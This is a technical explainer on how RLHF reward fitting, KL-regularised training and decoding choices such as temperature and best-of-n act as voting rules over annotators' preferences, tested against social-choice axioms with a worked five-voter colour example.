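# How sampling temperature and best-of-n decoding change the way a language model aggregates human preferences

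## What does it mean to say that a language model aggregates preferences?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn the preferences of many people into one collective decision. Its usual subject is elections, in which voters rank the candidates and a voting rule converts the rankings into a winner. In the past few years, researchers have applied the same mathematics to large language models, because developers train these models on the judgments of many people who disagree with one another.

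Training gives a language model a probability distribution over the answers it could write to a question. A separate step, called decoding, turns that distribution into text, and whoever runs the model chooses the decoding settings. Some settings draw answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, as in a lottery, so an answer with a probability of 30% appears in about 30% of conversations. Others return nearly the same high-probability answer every time, much like a voting rule that names a single winner. One trained model can therefore act as several voting rules, depending on its decoding settings. Social choice theorists study lotteries and winner-naming rules separately and hold them to different standards.

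### From comparisons to text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model on a large body of text and usually tune it on example conversations. The resulting distribution over answers is the *base policy*, written π_base. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are answers.

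Next come the people. Annotators see a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a *reward model* to these marks, a function that gives each answer y a score r(y). The usual fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, under which

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

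Two answers with equal scores each win half of their comparisons, and an answer with a 2-point lead wins 88% of them. Fitting means finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), points out that this step treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If the disagreements are real, fitting a single score per answer already aggregates the annotators' preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to.

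The developer then trains the policy to earn high reward without moving too far from where it started. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues the training maximises

E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the first term is the average reward of the answers that π produces, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from the base policy. If training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates, the result is the *tilted policy*:

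π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)).

The number β is the *tilt strength*: larger values move more probability towards high-reward answers. (Some papers attach β to the penalty instead, and their β is the inverse of this one.)

The decoder comes last. The *decoding temperature* T divides the model's log-probabilities when it generates text. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and values near zero put almost all of the probability on the most likely tokens. As T approaches zero, this becomes *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token. *Best-of-n* draws n complete answers independently, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one.

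This literature uses the word "temperature" for three different quantities. The first is the sampling temperature T, which applies when the model generates text. The second is the tilt strength β, which applies in training and is called the "inverse temperature" in both Halpern and colleagues' survey and Chen, He and colleagues (2026), *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. The survey also uses that phrase for η, which describes how reliably annotators report their own preferences. When η is large, they almost always mark the answer they like better, and when η is near zero, they choose almost at random. Someone running a finished model can change only T.

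### Five people and three answers

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three answers to a question about the best colour: red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Two people rank them R, G, B from best to worst, and the other three rank them B, R, G. Each cell in the table counts the people who prefer the answer in the row to the answer in the column.

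| | over R | over G | over B | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| G | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

Blue beats both red and green by three to two. This makes it a *Condorcet winner*, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others in a head-to-head comparison. Blue is also the first choice of three of the five people.

Red, however, has the most wins when each row is added up, with 7 against 6 for blue. Five of red's wins are over green, because all five people prefer red to green. This makes green *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that everyone prefers the same other answer to it. Dividing the totals by ten gives each answer's *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, which is 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green.

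Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these fifteen comparisons gives about 1.55 for R and 1.24 for B, with G set to 0 (only the differences between scores matter). The order matches that of the Borda scores, as it always does in an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit. A reward model trained on these five people's comparisons therefore ranks red above the colour that most of them wanted.

### Matching the two vocabularies

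Maura-Rivero and colleagues fix a prompt and treat every possible response, up to some maximum length, as a candidate and the annotators as voters. The trained model assigns each response a probability that depends on the annotators' preferences. This makes the model a *probabilistic social choice function*, a rule that takes in everyone's preferences and returns a lottery over the candidates instead of the single winner that an ordinary social choice function returns. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) locates the vote in the training loss, which it calls a "hidden ballot box". The loss combines the annotators' conflicting comparisons, and optimisation turns the result into a policy.

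| Social choice | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Voter | Annotator |
| Ballot | The pairs of answers an annotator has compared |
| Candidate | A possible answer to the prompt |
| Voting rule | Reward fitting, policy training and decoding, taken together |
| Outcome | A lottery over answers, or one returned answer |

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists several ways in which training a language model on human preferences differs from an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while a model can write an endless variety of texts. Textbook voters rank every candidate, but each annotator sees only a handful of pairs, and most possible answers are never shown to any annotator. Training must also produce a function that can score texts nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt and its answer together as one candidate, because a reward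 model must score answers to every prompt with the same parameters.

A voter can also be a written principle, such as helpfulness or honesty. Some developers have annotators, or another model, compare answers against such principles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter with its own ranking. The arithmetic stays the same, but a unanimous vote becomes more plausible, because three principles can easily agree on a pair of answers, while three thousand annotators probably will not.

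### The axioms

Social choice theorists judge rules by *axioms*, requirements that a rule should meet whatever the voters prefer. Axioms are appealing when people disagree about values, in large part because theorists can apply them without knowing a "correct" answer. Most axioms were first written for rules that pick a winner. They have to be restated for lotteries, and sometimes there is more than one way to do this.

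*Anonymity* means that the outcome does not depend on who holds which ranking. If two people swap ballots, a rule that names a winner must name the same one, and a lottery must keep the same probabilities. *Neutrality* means that the outcome does not depend on what the answers are called. If every voter exchanges "red" and "blue" on their ballot, the winner or the two probabilities must switch too. Elections usually satisfy both properties by default, but preference training guarantees neither. An annotator who labels ten times as many pairs contributes ten times as many terms to the loss, and a base policy that writes "blue" more often than "red" gives blue an advantage before any preferences are counted.

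*Pareto efficiency*, which many papers call unanimity, means that a rule never picks an answer if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. In the example, this rules out G. For lotteries, the strict form gives such a dominated answer zero probability, while the weaker form requires only that it get less probability than the answer that dominates it. A lottery with 50% on R, 40% on B and 10% on G satisfies only the weaker form.

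*Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to name the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. For lotteries, the direct translation is to put all of the probability on that answer. No tilted policy with a finite β can do this, because it leaves some probability on every answer that had any under the base policy. For that reason Chen and colleagues, who study a training method with the same kind of KL penalty, use a weaker form called "Condorcet-top", which requires the Condorcet winner to get strictly more probability than any other single answer. That probability can still be very small. With a thousand answers, 1% is enough if every other answer gets less.

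"Condorcet" means different things in different papers. Dai and Fleisig keep the name but replace the majority vote with an average of preference strengths. Suppose the two people who rank red first prefer it to blue by 10 points each, and the other three prefer blue to red by 1 point each. The average then favours red by 3.4 points, so their version requires red to score above blue, although blue wins the vote. Their standard is defensible, but in this report a Condorcet winner is always the winner of head-to-head majority votes.

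*Monotonicity* requires that added support never hurt an option. If a rule selects B, and some people then move B up in their rankings and change nothing else, the rule must still select B. For a lottery, such a change must not lower B's probability.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* has caused more confusion than any other axiom on the list because the name covers two properties. In the version from voting theory, whether the collective ranking places R above B may depend only on how each person ranks R against B. For a rule that only names a winner, this means that changes of opinion about G must never switch the winner from B to R. The count of pairwise wins violates the axiom in the colour example. With only red and blue on the ballot, blue wins three to two, but when green is added, red wins seven to six, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The corresponding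 axiom for lotteries lets people rank lotteries as well as answers, and requires the collective ranking of lotteries over any subset of answers to depend only on how people rank those lotteries.

The other property, from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, concerns ratios of probabilities. If R is twice as likely as B on one menu of answers, R must be twice as likely as B on every menu that includes both. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that RLHF violates independence, while an earlier paper by Xu and colleagues found that RLHF satisfies it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction by noting that Xu and colleagues meant Luce's version of independence.

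The tilted policy shows how both findings can be right. With a uniform base policy and β = 1, the fitted scores make R about 1.36 times as likely as B. If G is removed from the answers the model can generate and the scores stay the same, the ratio is still 1.36, as Luce's version requires. If G is instead removed from the comparison data and the scores are refitted, the ratio falls to 0.67, because B wins three of the five remaining comparisons. R and B have then switched order, which is the failure that voting theorists care about.

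*Clone independence* means that adding a clone, an answer so similar to another that everyone ranks the two next to each other, should not change which answer wins, except that the clone may win in place of its original. For a lottery, the original and its clone should together get the probability that the original had alone, and every other answer should keep its own. Clones are rare in elections but common among the answers of language models, which can phrase the same point in dozens of ways. Suppose somebody adds "azure", a clone of blue, directly below blue on all five ballots. Blue gains five wins over azure and now has 11, while red gains two and has 9, so the count of pairwise wins elects blue instead of red.

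Luce's property also conflicts with clone independence. Xu and colleagues give an example in which people choose between cats and dogs, and then get "felines" as a third option. Suppose "cat" and "dog" start at 50% each. If "feline" gets the same weight as "cat" and the ratio of cat to dog stays fixed, as Luce's property requires, each option ends up at a third, so "dog" drops from 50% to a third because a synonym for "cat" was added. Halpern and colleagues describe a weaker form of clone independence for reward models, which requires only that adding a near-duplicate not change the other scores by much, but ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't satisfy even this weaker form.

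*Proportionality* makes sense only for lotteries, or for a winner-naming rule that runs many times with some variation. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) group people by their favourite answer and ask that each favourite get a probability of at least α times its group's share of the population. With α = 1 the lottery must match the shares exactly, giving 60% blue, 40% red and no green. *Random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and returns that person's favourite, always does this. It conflicts with the strong form of Condorcet consistency, under which blue gets all the probability. Kim and colleagues' axiom depends only on first choices, so it makes no difference that the three people who prefer blue would accept red before green.

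*Continuity* requires that a small change in the population produce only a small change in the outcome. A rule that names a single winner satisfies this only if it names the same answer for every population, because no answer lies between red and blue. If the share of people who rank B first grows from the example's 60%, counting pairwise wins still selects red until the share reaches two thirds, then switches to blue. Kim and colleagues use a simpler case with two answers and two groups of almost equal size. Training without a KL penalty puts all the probability on the slightly larger group's answer, so a tiny shift in opinion, or a small error in measuring it, can reverse the policy completely. A lottery can avoid this jump but does not necessarily do so.

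*Strategyproofness* means that nobody can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences. For lotteries, the usual definition assumes that people value a lottery by its average utility, and requires that no false report raise that average for any utilities consistent with the person's true ranking. Kim and colleagues propose a looser guarantee, *bounded manipulability*, which caps the probability that a group can win for its favourite by misreporting. The cap rises with the group's true size. In the strictest form, the three people who prefer blue could never push blue's probability above 60%. An individual may still gain by misreporting, but the guarantee limits how over-represented a group can become.

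### Why the reward can pass a test that the answer fails

Most results in this literature concern the reward, but users see only the language model's answers. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not lead to a policy that shares them.

Take Pareto efficiency. Hollender and Kraiczy reason that if one response beats another on every principle, it should get the higher reward and therefore be more likely to come out of the model. The "therefore" needs help from the base policy. In the tilted policy,

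π(R) / π(G) = [π_base(R) / π_base(G)] · exp(β (r(R) − r(G))).

Giving red a higher reward than green guarantees only that training raises red's probability relative to green's. Suppose the base policy writes "green" 80% of the time, and "red" and "blue" 10% each. All five people rank red above green, and the reward passes the unanimity test because it scores red 1.55 points higher. At β = 1, however, the trained policy still gives about 50% to green, 29% to red and 21% to blue, so green remains the most probable answer. Red overtakes green only once β exceeds about 1.35.

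The decoding method also changes which colour the model returns. At β = 1, greedy decoding returns green every time (treating each colour as a single token), whereas best-of-4 returns it only if all four drafts are green, which happens about 6% of the time. At β = 2, red is the most likely colour at 52%, so greedy decoding returns red, while sampling at temperature one still returns green in 19% of conversations. The strict Pareto test gives different results across these cases, even though the annotators and reward model are the same throughout and the trained policy is the same within each value of β.

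The base policy can also make the trained policy satisfy an axiom that the reward violates. If the base policy puts 50% on blue and 25% on each of the others, and β = 1, the trained policy gives blue 55% and red 37%. Blue, the Condorcet winner, then has the largest share even though the reward ranks it below red. This is luck, because the annotators did not choose the base policy and a different one could reverse the order.

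Maura-Rivero and colleagues set this complication aside by assuming a negligible KL penalty, so that nearly all of the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. They argue that a real penalty makes things worse, if anything, because it leaves the model between the annotators' preferences and a base policy that only predicts text. That seems fair for a normative complaint about RLHF, but axiom results about the reward carry over directly only when β is very large.

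A learned reward can rank an answer above one that everyone prefers, even when the aggregation rule behind it never would. Counting pairwise wins rules out this mistake, and so does a Bradley–Terry fit if every answer can have its own free score. But real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features and found cases where everyone prefers one response but the best-fitting reward favours the other. Because the parameters are fitted to all comparisons at once, the fit can misrank a unanimous pair whose features barely differ if doing so improves the fit on the many pairs whose features differ a lot. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with bounded parameters. These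 are existence proofs on constructed data, so they don't show how often a production reward model makes this mistake.

### Do the classical axioms belong here at all?

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the comparison with voting. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's impossibility theorem directly. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, any rule that satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence and produces transitive collective preferences (if society prefers a to b and b to c, it prefers a to c) must be one under which a single person dictates every decision. Mishra concludes that no voting rule lets developers align a model through RLHF while respecting democratic norms.

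Arrow's theorem applies to the ranking inside an idealised reward model, but its implication there is narrower than the conclusion suggests. Ranking by Borda score is transitive because the scores are numbers, and it satisfies Pareto efficiency and has no dictator. It must therefore violate independence, as it does when green is added in the colour example. When the outcome is a lottery, the theorem in its original form no longer applies. *Maximal lotteries*, which no other lottery beats in expected majority comparison, satisfy suitably adapted versions of Arrow's axioms.

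Dai and Fleisig think the axioms need rebuilding first. In their view, an axiom for preference training must apply to scores rather than winners, and it must be explicit about whether it covers only the answers that annotators compared or also the ones they never saw. Their version of unanimity, for example, requires that if every voter, including people outside the annotator pool, prefers one text to another by more than some margin, the scores also differ by more than that margin. They would drop resolvability (the rule never ends in a tie) and majority (an answer that most people rank first must win) because they see no clear translation for either when choosing a single winner is no longer the main objective. They consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring function.

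The point about unseen answers is hard to dispute, and theorems about a fixed list of candidates should include that caveat. The case against the majority axiom is weaker because it considers only the reward model. Greedy decoding and best-of-n each return one answer to the person asking, so if most annotators ranked a different answer first, the claim that the majority lost has a clear meaning. A similar reply applies to strategyproofness when a prompt has only a few sensible answers, as a yes-or-no question does.

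There are so many possible summaries of the French Revolution that probably no single one would beat every other in a majority vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore use the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers in which each member beats every answer outside the group. This set always exists, so a rule can be designed to choose only from it. The larger the set, the less this requirement constrains a model, and if majority preferences form a cycle that includes every answer, the set contains them all.

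## Which voting rule is already inside the reward model?

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda score, as in the colour example, if the developer knows the whole population's preferences and gives every answer its own free score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

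### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

Fix a prompt, and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws answers for comparison. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) for the function that turns a score difference into a predicted share. The fit minimises

L(r) = −E[ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) ],

with y and z drawn independently from D. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every answer y, this gives the first-order condition

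E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) ] = E_z[ P(y ≻ z) ].

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, its average win rate against answers drawn from D. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. With the fitted scores held fixed, let f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))] be the predicted win rate of an answer with score t. The condition then becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every y. Since f always rises with t, one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

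The best-fitting scores are not always finite. If everyone prefers one answer to all the others, raising its score always improves the fit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that each answer's observed win rate then equals its predicted win rate plus a multiple of its score. That sum rises with the score, so ranking the answers by score still gives the Borda ranking.

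The colour example has a finite minimum without a penalty. Fitting scores to uniformly drawn pairs gives 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, which predict the following shares.

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The observed and predicted win rates both average 70% for red, 60% for blue and 20% for green. The first-order condition therefore holds, but the fit is off by about 18 percentage points on every pair and predicts the wrong majority winner between red and blue.

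The error appears only when the fit has to reconcile several pairs. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that the same loss recovers the majority's choice when applied to a single pair. When fitted to red and blue alone, it puts blue ahead by 0.41.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability over depth of support. Red fits because it is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. Critics usually complain that such a rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The Borda winner can also differ from the answer with the highest average benefit, because a comparison does not record how strongly someone prefers one answer to the other.

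The "voters" can be criteria as well as people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction the annotator was following. For example, Anthropic's public preference dataset has some comparisons that reward helpfulness and others that reward harmlessness, so a reward model trained on both takes a Borda count across the two criteria. The researchers also imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which seriously harms the few students who need them.

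### The comparison set is part of the rule

The Borda score depends on the distribution D, so the ranking depends on which answers the developer offers for comparison. Suppose green makes up a share g of the answers drawn, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie. Then red's Borda score minus blue's is 0.5g − 0.1, so red leads only if green makes up more than a fifth of the answers. If green's share is 10% and red and blue split the rest equally, the fitted reward is about 0.21 higher for blue than for red.

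In the standard pipeline, the compared answers come from the model before preference training. If that model rarely writes "green", blue does well in the comparisons. The base policy therefore influences the reward as well as directly affecting the tilted policy.

Near-duplicates change the result in the same way. In the earlier example with azure, everyone placed the clone just below blue. Suppose instead that the comparison set contains several phrasings of "blue" that are so alike that annotators split evenly between them. Refitting the scores with uniform pairs, and green fixed at 0, gives:

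| Phrasings of blue | Red | Each phrasing of blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Red's lead over blue depends on red's wins over green, and each extra phrasing makes green a smaller part of the comparison set. The second phrasing cuts the lead to one-third of its original size, the third phrasing removes it, and the fourth puts blue ahead. Red's lead over green also falls by more than half, although all five people still prefer red to green.

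Procaccia and colleagues, who proved that the standard fit has this weakness, propose a weighted version. Each answer gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two answers. If four phrasings of blue are nearly identical, they share the weight that one phrasing would have had, and the scores return to roughly their original values. In a case study with one prompt and language models as annotators, adding clones changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one. The weighted version requires a measure of distance between texts, so the developer still has to decide which answers count as nearly the same.

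The reward model can also treat different answers as the same. It usually computes its score from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, so two answers with the same embedding must get the same score. If red and green had the same embedding, the best fit would score blue 0.41 above both.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the avoidable error of a reward model into two parts. One is the information lost when the embedding merges answers that people can tell apart. The other is the disagreement that no single set of scores can reproduce, like the 18-point misses in the colour example. A richer embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes more conflicting comparisons. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total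 error was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size.

### Majority-vote labels give a different ranking

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule before any policy training or decoding. Every win rate in the data becomes 0 or 1, so an answer's average win rate is the share of its head-to-head contests that it wins. By the same proof as before, the fitted reward now ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first.

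But the gaps between the scores lose most of their meaning. Blue now wins all of its recorded comparisons, so the fit would have no finite minimum without a penalty on squared scores, and the strength of that penalty determines how far apart the answers end up. With one majority label per pair and a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of squared scores, neighbouring colours are about 1.8 points apart at λ = 0.1 and 3.4 points apart at λ = 0.01. In both cases, blue leads red by as much as red leads green, even though the vote for blue over red was three to two and the vote for red over green was unanimous.

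Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use the link to Copeland to defend ordinary RLHF. The method works well in practice even though it violates many axioms, and they explain this by arguing that the usual analysis assumes the wrong kind of data. They assume instead that exactly one person labels each pair of answers, because a second label would double the cost. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle even if one person provides them all.

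Under these assumptions, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, so ordinary training and training on majority labels are the same. Xiao and colleagues prove that the reward ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. It also satisfies *pairwise majority consistency*, meaning that if the majority preferences form a complete ranking, the reward reproduces it. The reward still fails Pareto efficiency, because three labels that form a cycle produce three equal scores, even though each recorded comparison is unanimous among the people who made it.

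This defence has a weakness, since each "majority" is one person. Suppose a different randomly drawn person labels each pair of colours. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Red wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the remaining 24% of datasets contain a cycle. The reward reproduces the recorded winner, but that winner is more often red than blue, which a majority prefers in each comparison. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts should also pool their single labels to some extent, so average win rates again influence the fit. Xiao and colleagues describe the good behaviour as "largely incidental" and recommend majority labels when a developer can afford several annotators per pair.

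### How shared parameters can reverse a unanimous preference

Every ranking result so far assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* showed that Pareto efficiency can fail for a linear reward, r(y) = θ · φ(y), where training adjusts only the weights θ on fixed features φ(y). Each recorded preference for y over z adds ℓ(r(z) − r(y)) to the loss. If ℓ takes a value below ℓ(0) and is either strictly convex or convex and nondecreasing, as the Bradley–Terry loss is, then some combination of answers, features and voters violates Pareto efficiency. The same construction also violates pairwise majority consistency.

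The counterexample needs only two features. Suppose answer a is at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters want a high sum of the features and rank the answers a, b, c, while the rest want a low first feature and rank them c, b, a. The Bradley–Terry fit gives about 0.47 points per unit of the first feature and nothing for the second. Adding a near-copy of each answer barely changes the fit. If the copy of c is at (−0.01, 0.02), its features have a higher sum than c's and its first feature is lower, so both groups prefer it to c, but the reward ranks it slightly below c.

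Hollender and Kraiczy trace the reversal to the voters' disagreement about the other pairs. Large weights would produce high loss on the comparisons that the reward gets wrong, so the fit keeps θ small and has limited total weight to distribute across the features. A unanimous pair whose features differ by a few hundredths has almost no influence on that distribution. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear reward can recover Pareto efficiency in an idealised dataset where the feature differences between compared options cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

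Majority labels do not solve this problem either. With a linear reward, they restore pairwise majority consistency, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority sometimes violates Pareto efficiency. The paper's alternative, *Leximax Copeland subject to PO*, uses Copeland scores to choose among the rankings that a linear reward can represent and that respect unanimous preferences. It satisfies both axioms, but it is combinatorial and does not fit easily into ordinary gradient descent training.

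### Losses designed for other rules

An and colleagues change the loss to try to make ordinary gradient training follow one of two other voting rules, the Copeland rule or the *Kemeny rule*. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For the five people in the example, the Kemeny ranking is blue, red, green. It contradicts 4 of the 15 comparisons, while the Borda ranking of red, blue, green contradicts 5.

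The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as the reward model scores the rejected response further above the preferred one. The "soft Kemeny" loss levels off, so each comparison that the scores contradict adds about the same amount to the total however large the score gap is, and the total approximates a count of those comparisons. The "soft Copeland" loss also uses a function that levels off, with a small penalty on large gaps to keep the scores finite.

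The case for the Copeland version is incomplete because the proof that its minimum follows the majority covers only one pair at a time. When the loss is summed over several pairs and its curve becomes a sharp step, each pair counts in proportion to its vote margin, as in Kemeny's rule. Copeland's rule ignores margins. The two rules agree on the colour example but can choose different winners when majority preferences form a cycle.

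### What the decoder inherits

Reward learning produces a ranking of the answers and the gaps between their scores. Best-of-n uses only the ranking to choose among its drafts, so doubling every score would not change its choice. Sampling from the tilted policy also depends on the gaps, because scoring d points higher than a rival multiplies an answer's odds against that rival by exp(βd).

The same flaw in a reward can therefore matter a lot under one decoder and very little under another. In the two-feature example, the answer that everyone prefers scores only about 0.005 below the other answer. At β = 1, that difference changes the odds between them by about half a percent. But whenever these two are the highest-scoring drafts, best-of-n returns the one that everyone likes less.

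## What rule does a model follow when it is sampled at temperature one?

At temperature one, the decoder does not change the model's probabilities, so each output is a single draw from the trained policy. The model therefore follows whatever voting rule training built into its distribution.

### Why training ends in a lottery

Take one prompt and suppose that training reaches its exact optimum. Let Z be the sum of π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)) over all answers, so that the tilted policy is π\*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

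r(y) = (1/β) · [log π\*(y) − log π_base(y) + log Z].

Substituting this into the training objective cancels the base-policy terms. For any policy π, what remains is

E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base) = (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so the tilted policy π\* is the only optimum.

Without the penalty, the best policy would return the highest-scoring answer every time. The penalty spreads the probability out, and Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, stresses that the regularised policy is meant to keep lower-reward answers so that it stays near the base policy. Kang also shows that if all rewards lie between −B and B, training changes no answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(2βB). In the colour example, the highest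 and lowest scores differ by about 1.55, so at β = 1 no colour can become more than 4.7 times as likely. An answer that the base policy never writes stays at zero probability.

With a uniform base policy, the fitted scores give the five people's colours these probabilities:

| β | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% | 0.04% |

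Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect a policy trained with RLHF to lean towards red in this example. At β = 1 it does, but it still answers blue about 38% of the time.

Judging by the best guarantees Kang lists, developers also need more data to learn these probabilities than to learn which answer comes first. With n comparisons from the base policy, the known bound on the lottery's shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Kang proves that the expected loss from picking the wrong top answer shrinks exponentially in n. The proof assumes that annotators' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model (or its extension to longer lists) with some true reward, and that the best answer leads by a fixed margin. The choices of the five people in the example don't fit a Bradley–Terry model.

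### Independence, majorities and unanimity

The lottery has Luce's property while the rewards stay fixed. When the developer removes green from the comparisons and refits the rewards, the lottery loses that property and red loses its lead. An and colleagues report that, of the four criteria in their comparison, Borda-like scoring satisfies Pareto efficiency but violates independence, the Condorcet criterion and the majority-winner criterion.

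Blue, the Condorcet winner, has a lower probability than red at every positive β in the table, and its share never exceeds about 38%. Raising β increases the probability of answers whose reward is above the policy's current average. Blue's reward is above that average only while β is small, and once β approaches 1, raising it further moves probability from blue to red. For blue to lead, the base policy must write "blue" more often than "red", by a factor of at least 1.36 at β = 1 and about 1.8 at β = 2.

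The Borda ranking satisfies Pareto efficiency, but the lottery violates its strict form because green gets 11% at β = 1 although all five people prefer red. The weaker form requires only that green get less than red, and the lottery satisfies it when the base policy is uniform. Most of the output can still be bad. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to write red, blue or any of 98 other answers that everyone finds as poor as green, and the reward model scores all 98 at zero. At β = 1, each poor answer gets less than 1% and red gets 4%, which satisfies the weaker form, but the 98 answers together make up 92% of the output. Reducing that share to 3% requires a β of about 5. A language model has far more than 98 poor answers available, and it rarely produces them mainly because its base policy gives them low probability.

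Unlike a rule that picks one winner, the lottery changes continuously as preferences shift. If the share of people who prefer blue grows from 60% to two thirds, the probabilities of red and blue become equal at 45% each, with 9% for green. Beyond that point, blue is slightly more likely than red. The highest-reward answer switches abruptly from red to blue at two thirds, but at moderate β the probabilities barely change there. At very large β, almost all of the change happens in a narrow band around two thirds, so in practice the lottery also switches abruptly. Lowering the temperature at generation time sharpens the distribution in a related way.

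### What the base policy adds to the count

The tilted policy violates neutrality whenever the base policy is uneven. Halpern and colleagues identify the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one as the quantity that does follow the people's preferences. Dividing the tilted policy by the base policy gives exp(β r(y)) / Z, which follows the Borda order because the reward does. The three base policies below use the same fitted scores, with β = 1.

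| Base policy (red, blue, green) | Trained policy | Trained ÷ base |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 51%, 38%, 11% | 1.5, 1.1, 0.33 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 29%, 21%, 50% | 2.9, 2.1, 0.62 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 37%, 55%, 8% | 1.5, 1.1, 0.32 |

The trained policies differ in which answer is most likely or in how far it leads, but red's share always grows the most and green's always shrinks. Someone who sees only the model's answers can observe the middle column, and cannot tell from it how much of an answer's frequency comes from annotators.

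The table assumes that annotators compared the colours equally often. Suppose instead that they compared answers sampled from the base policy, which writes "green" 80% of the time. Red is then compared mostly with green, which it always beats, so red's fitted score rises to about 2.7 and blue's falls to about 0.7. The trained policy gives 61% to red, 31% to green and 8% to blue. Training on these comparisons has lowered blue's share from its initial 10%, even though a majority prefers blue to each alternative.

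### When the lottery matches the population

There is one case in which sampling at temperature one reproduces the division of opinion exactly. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b, and that a share p of people prefer a. A Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair has no conflict to reconcile, so σ(r(a) − r(b)) = p. With a uniform base policy and β = 1, the tilted policy gives

π(a) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = p.

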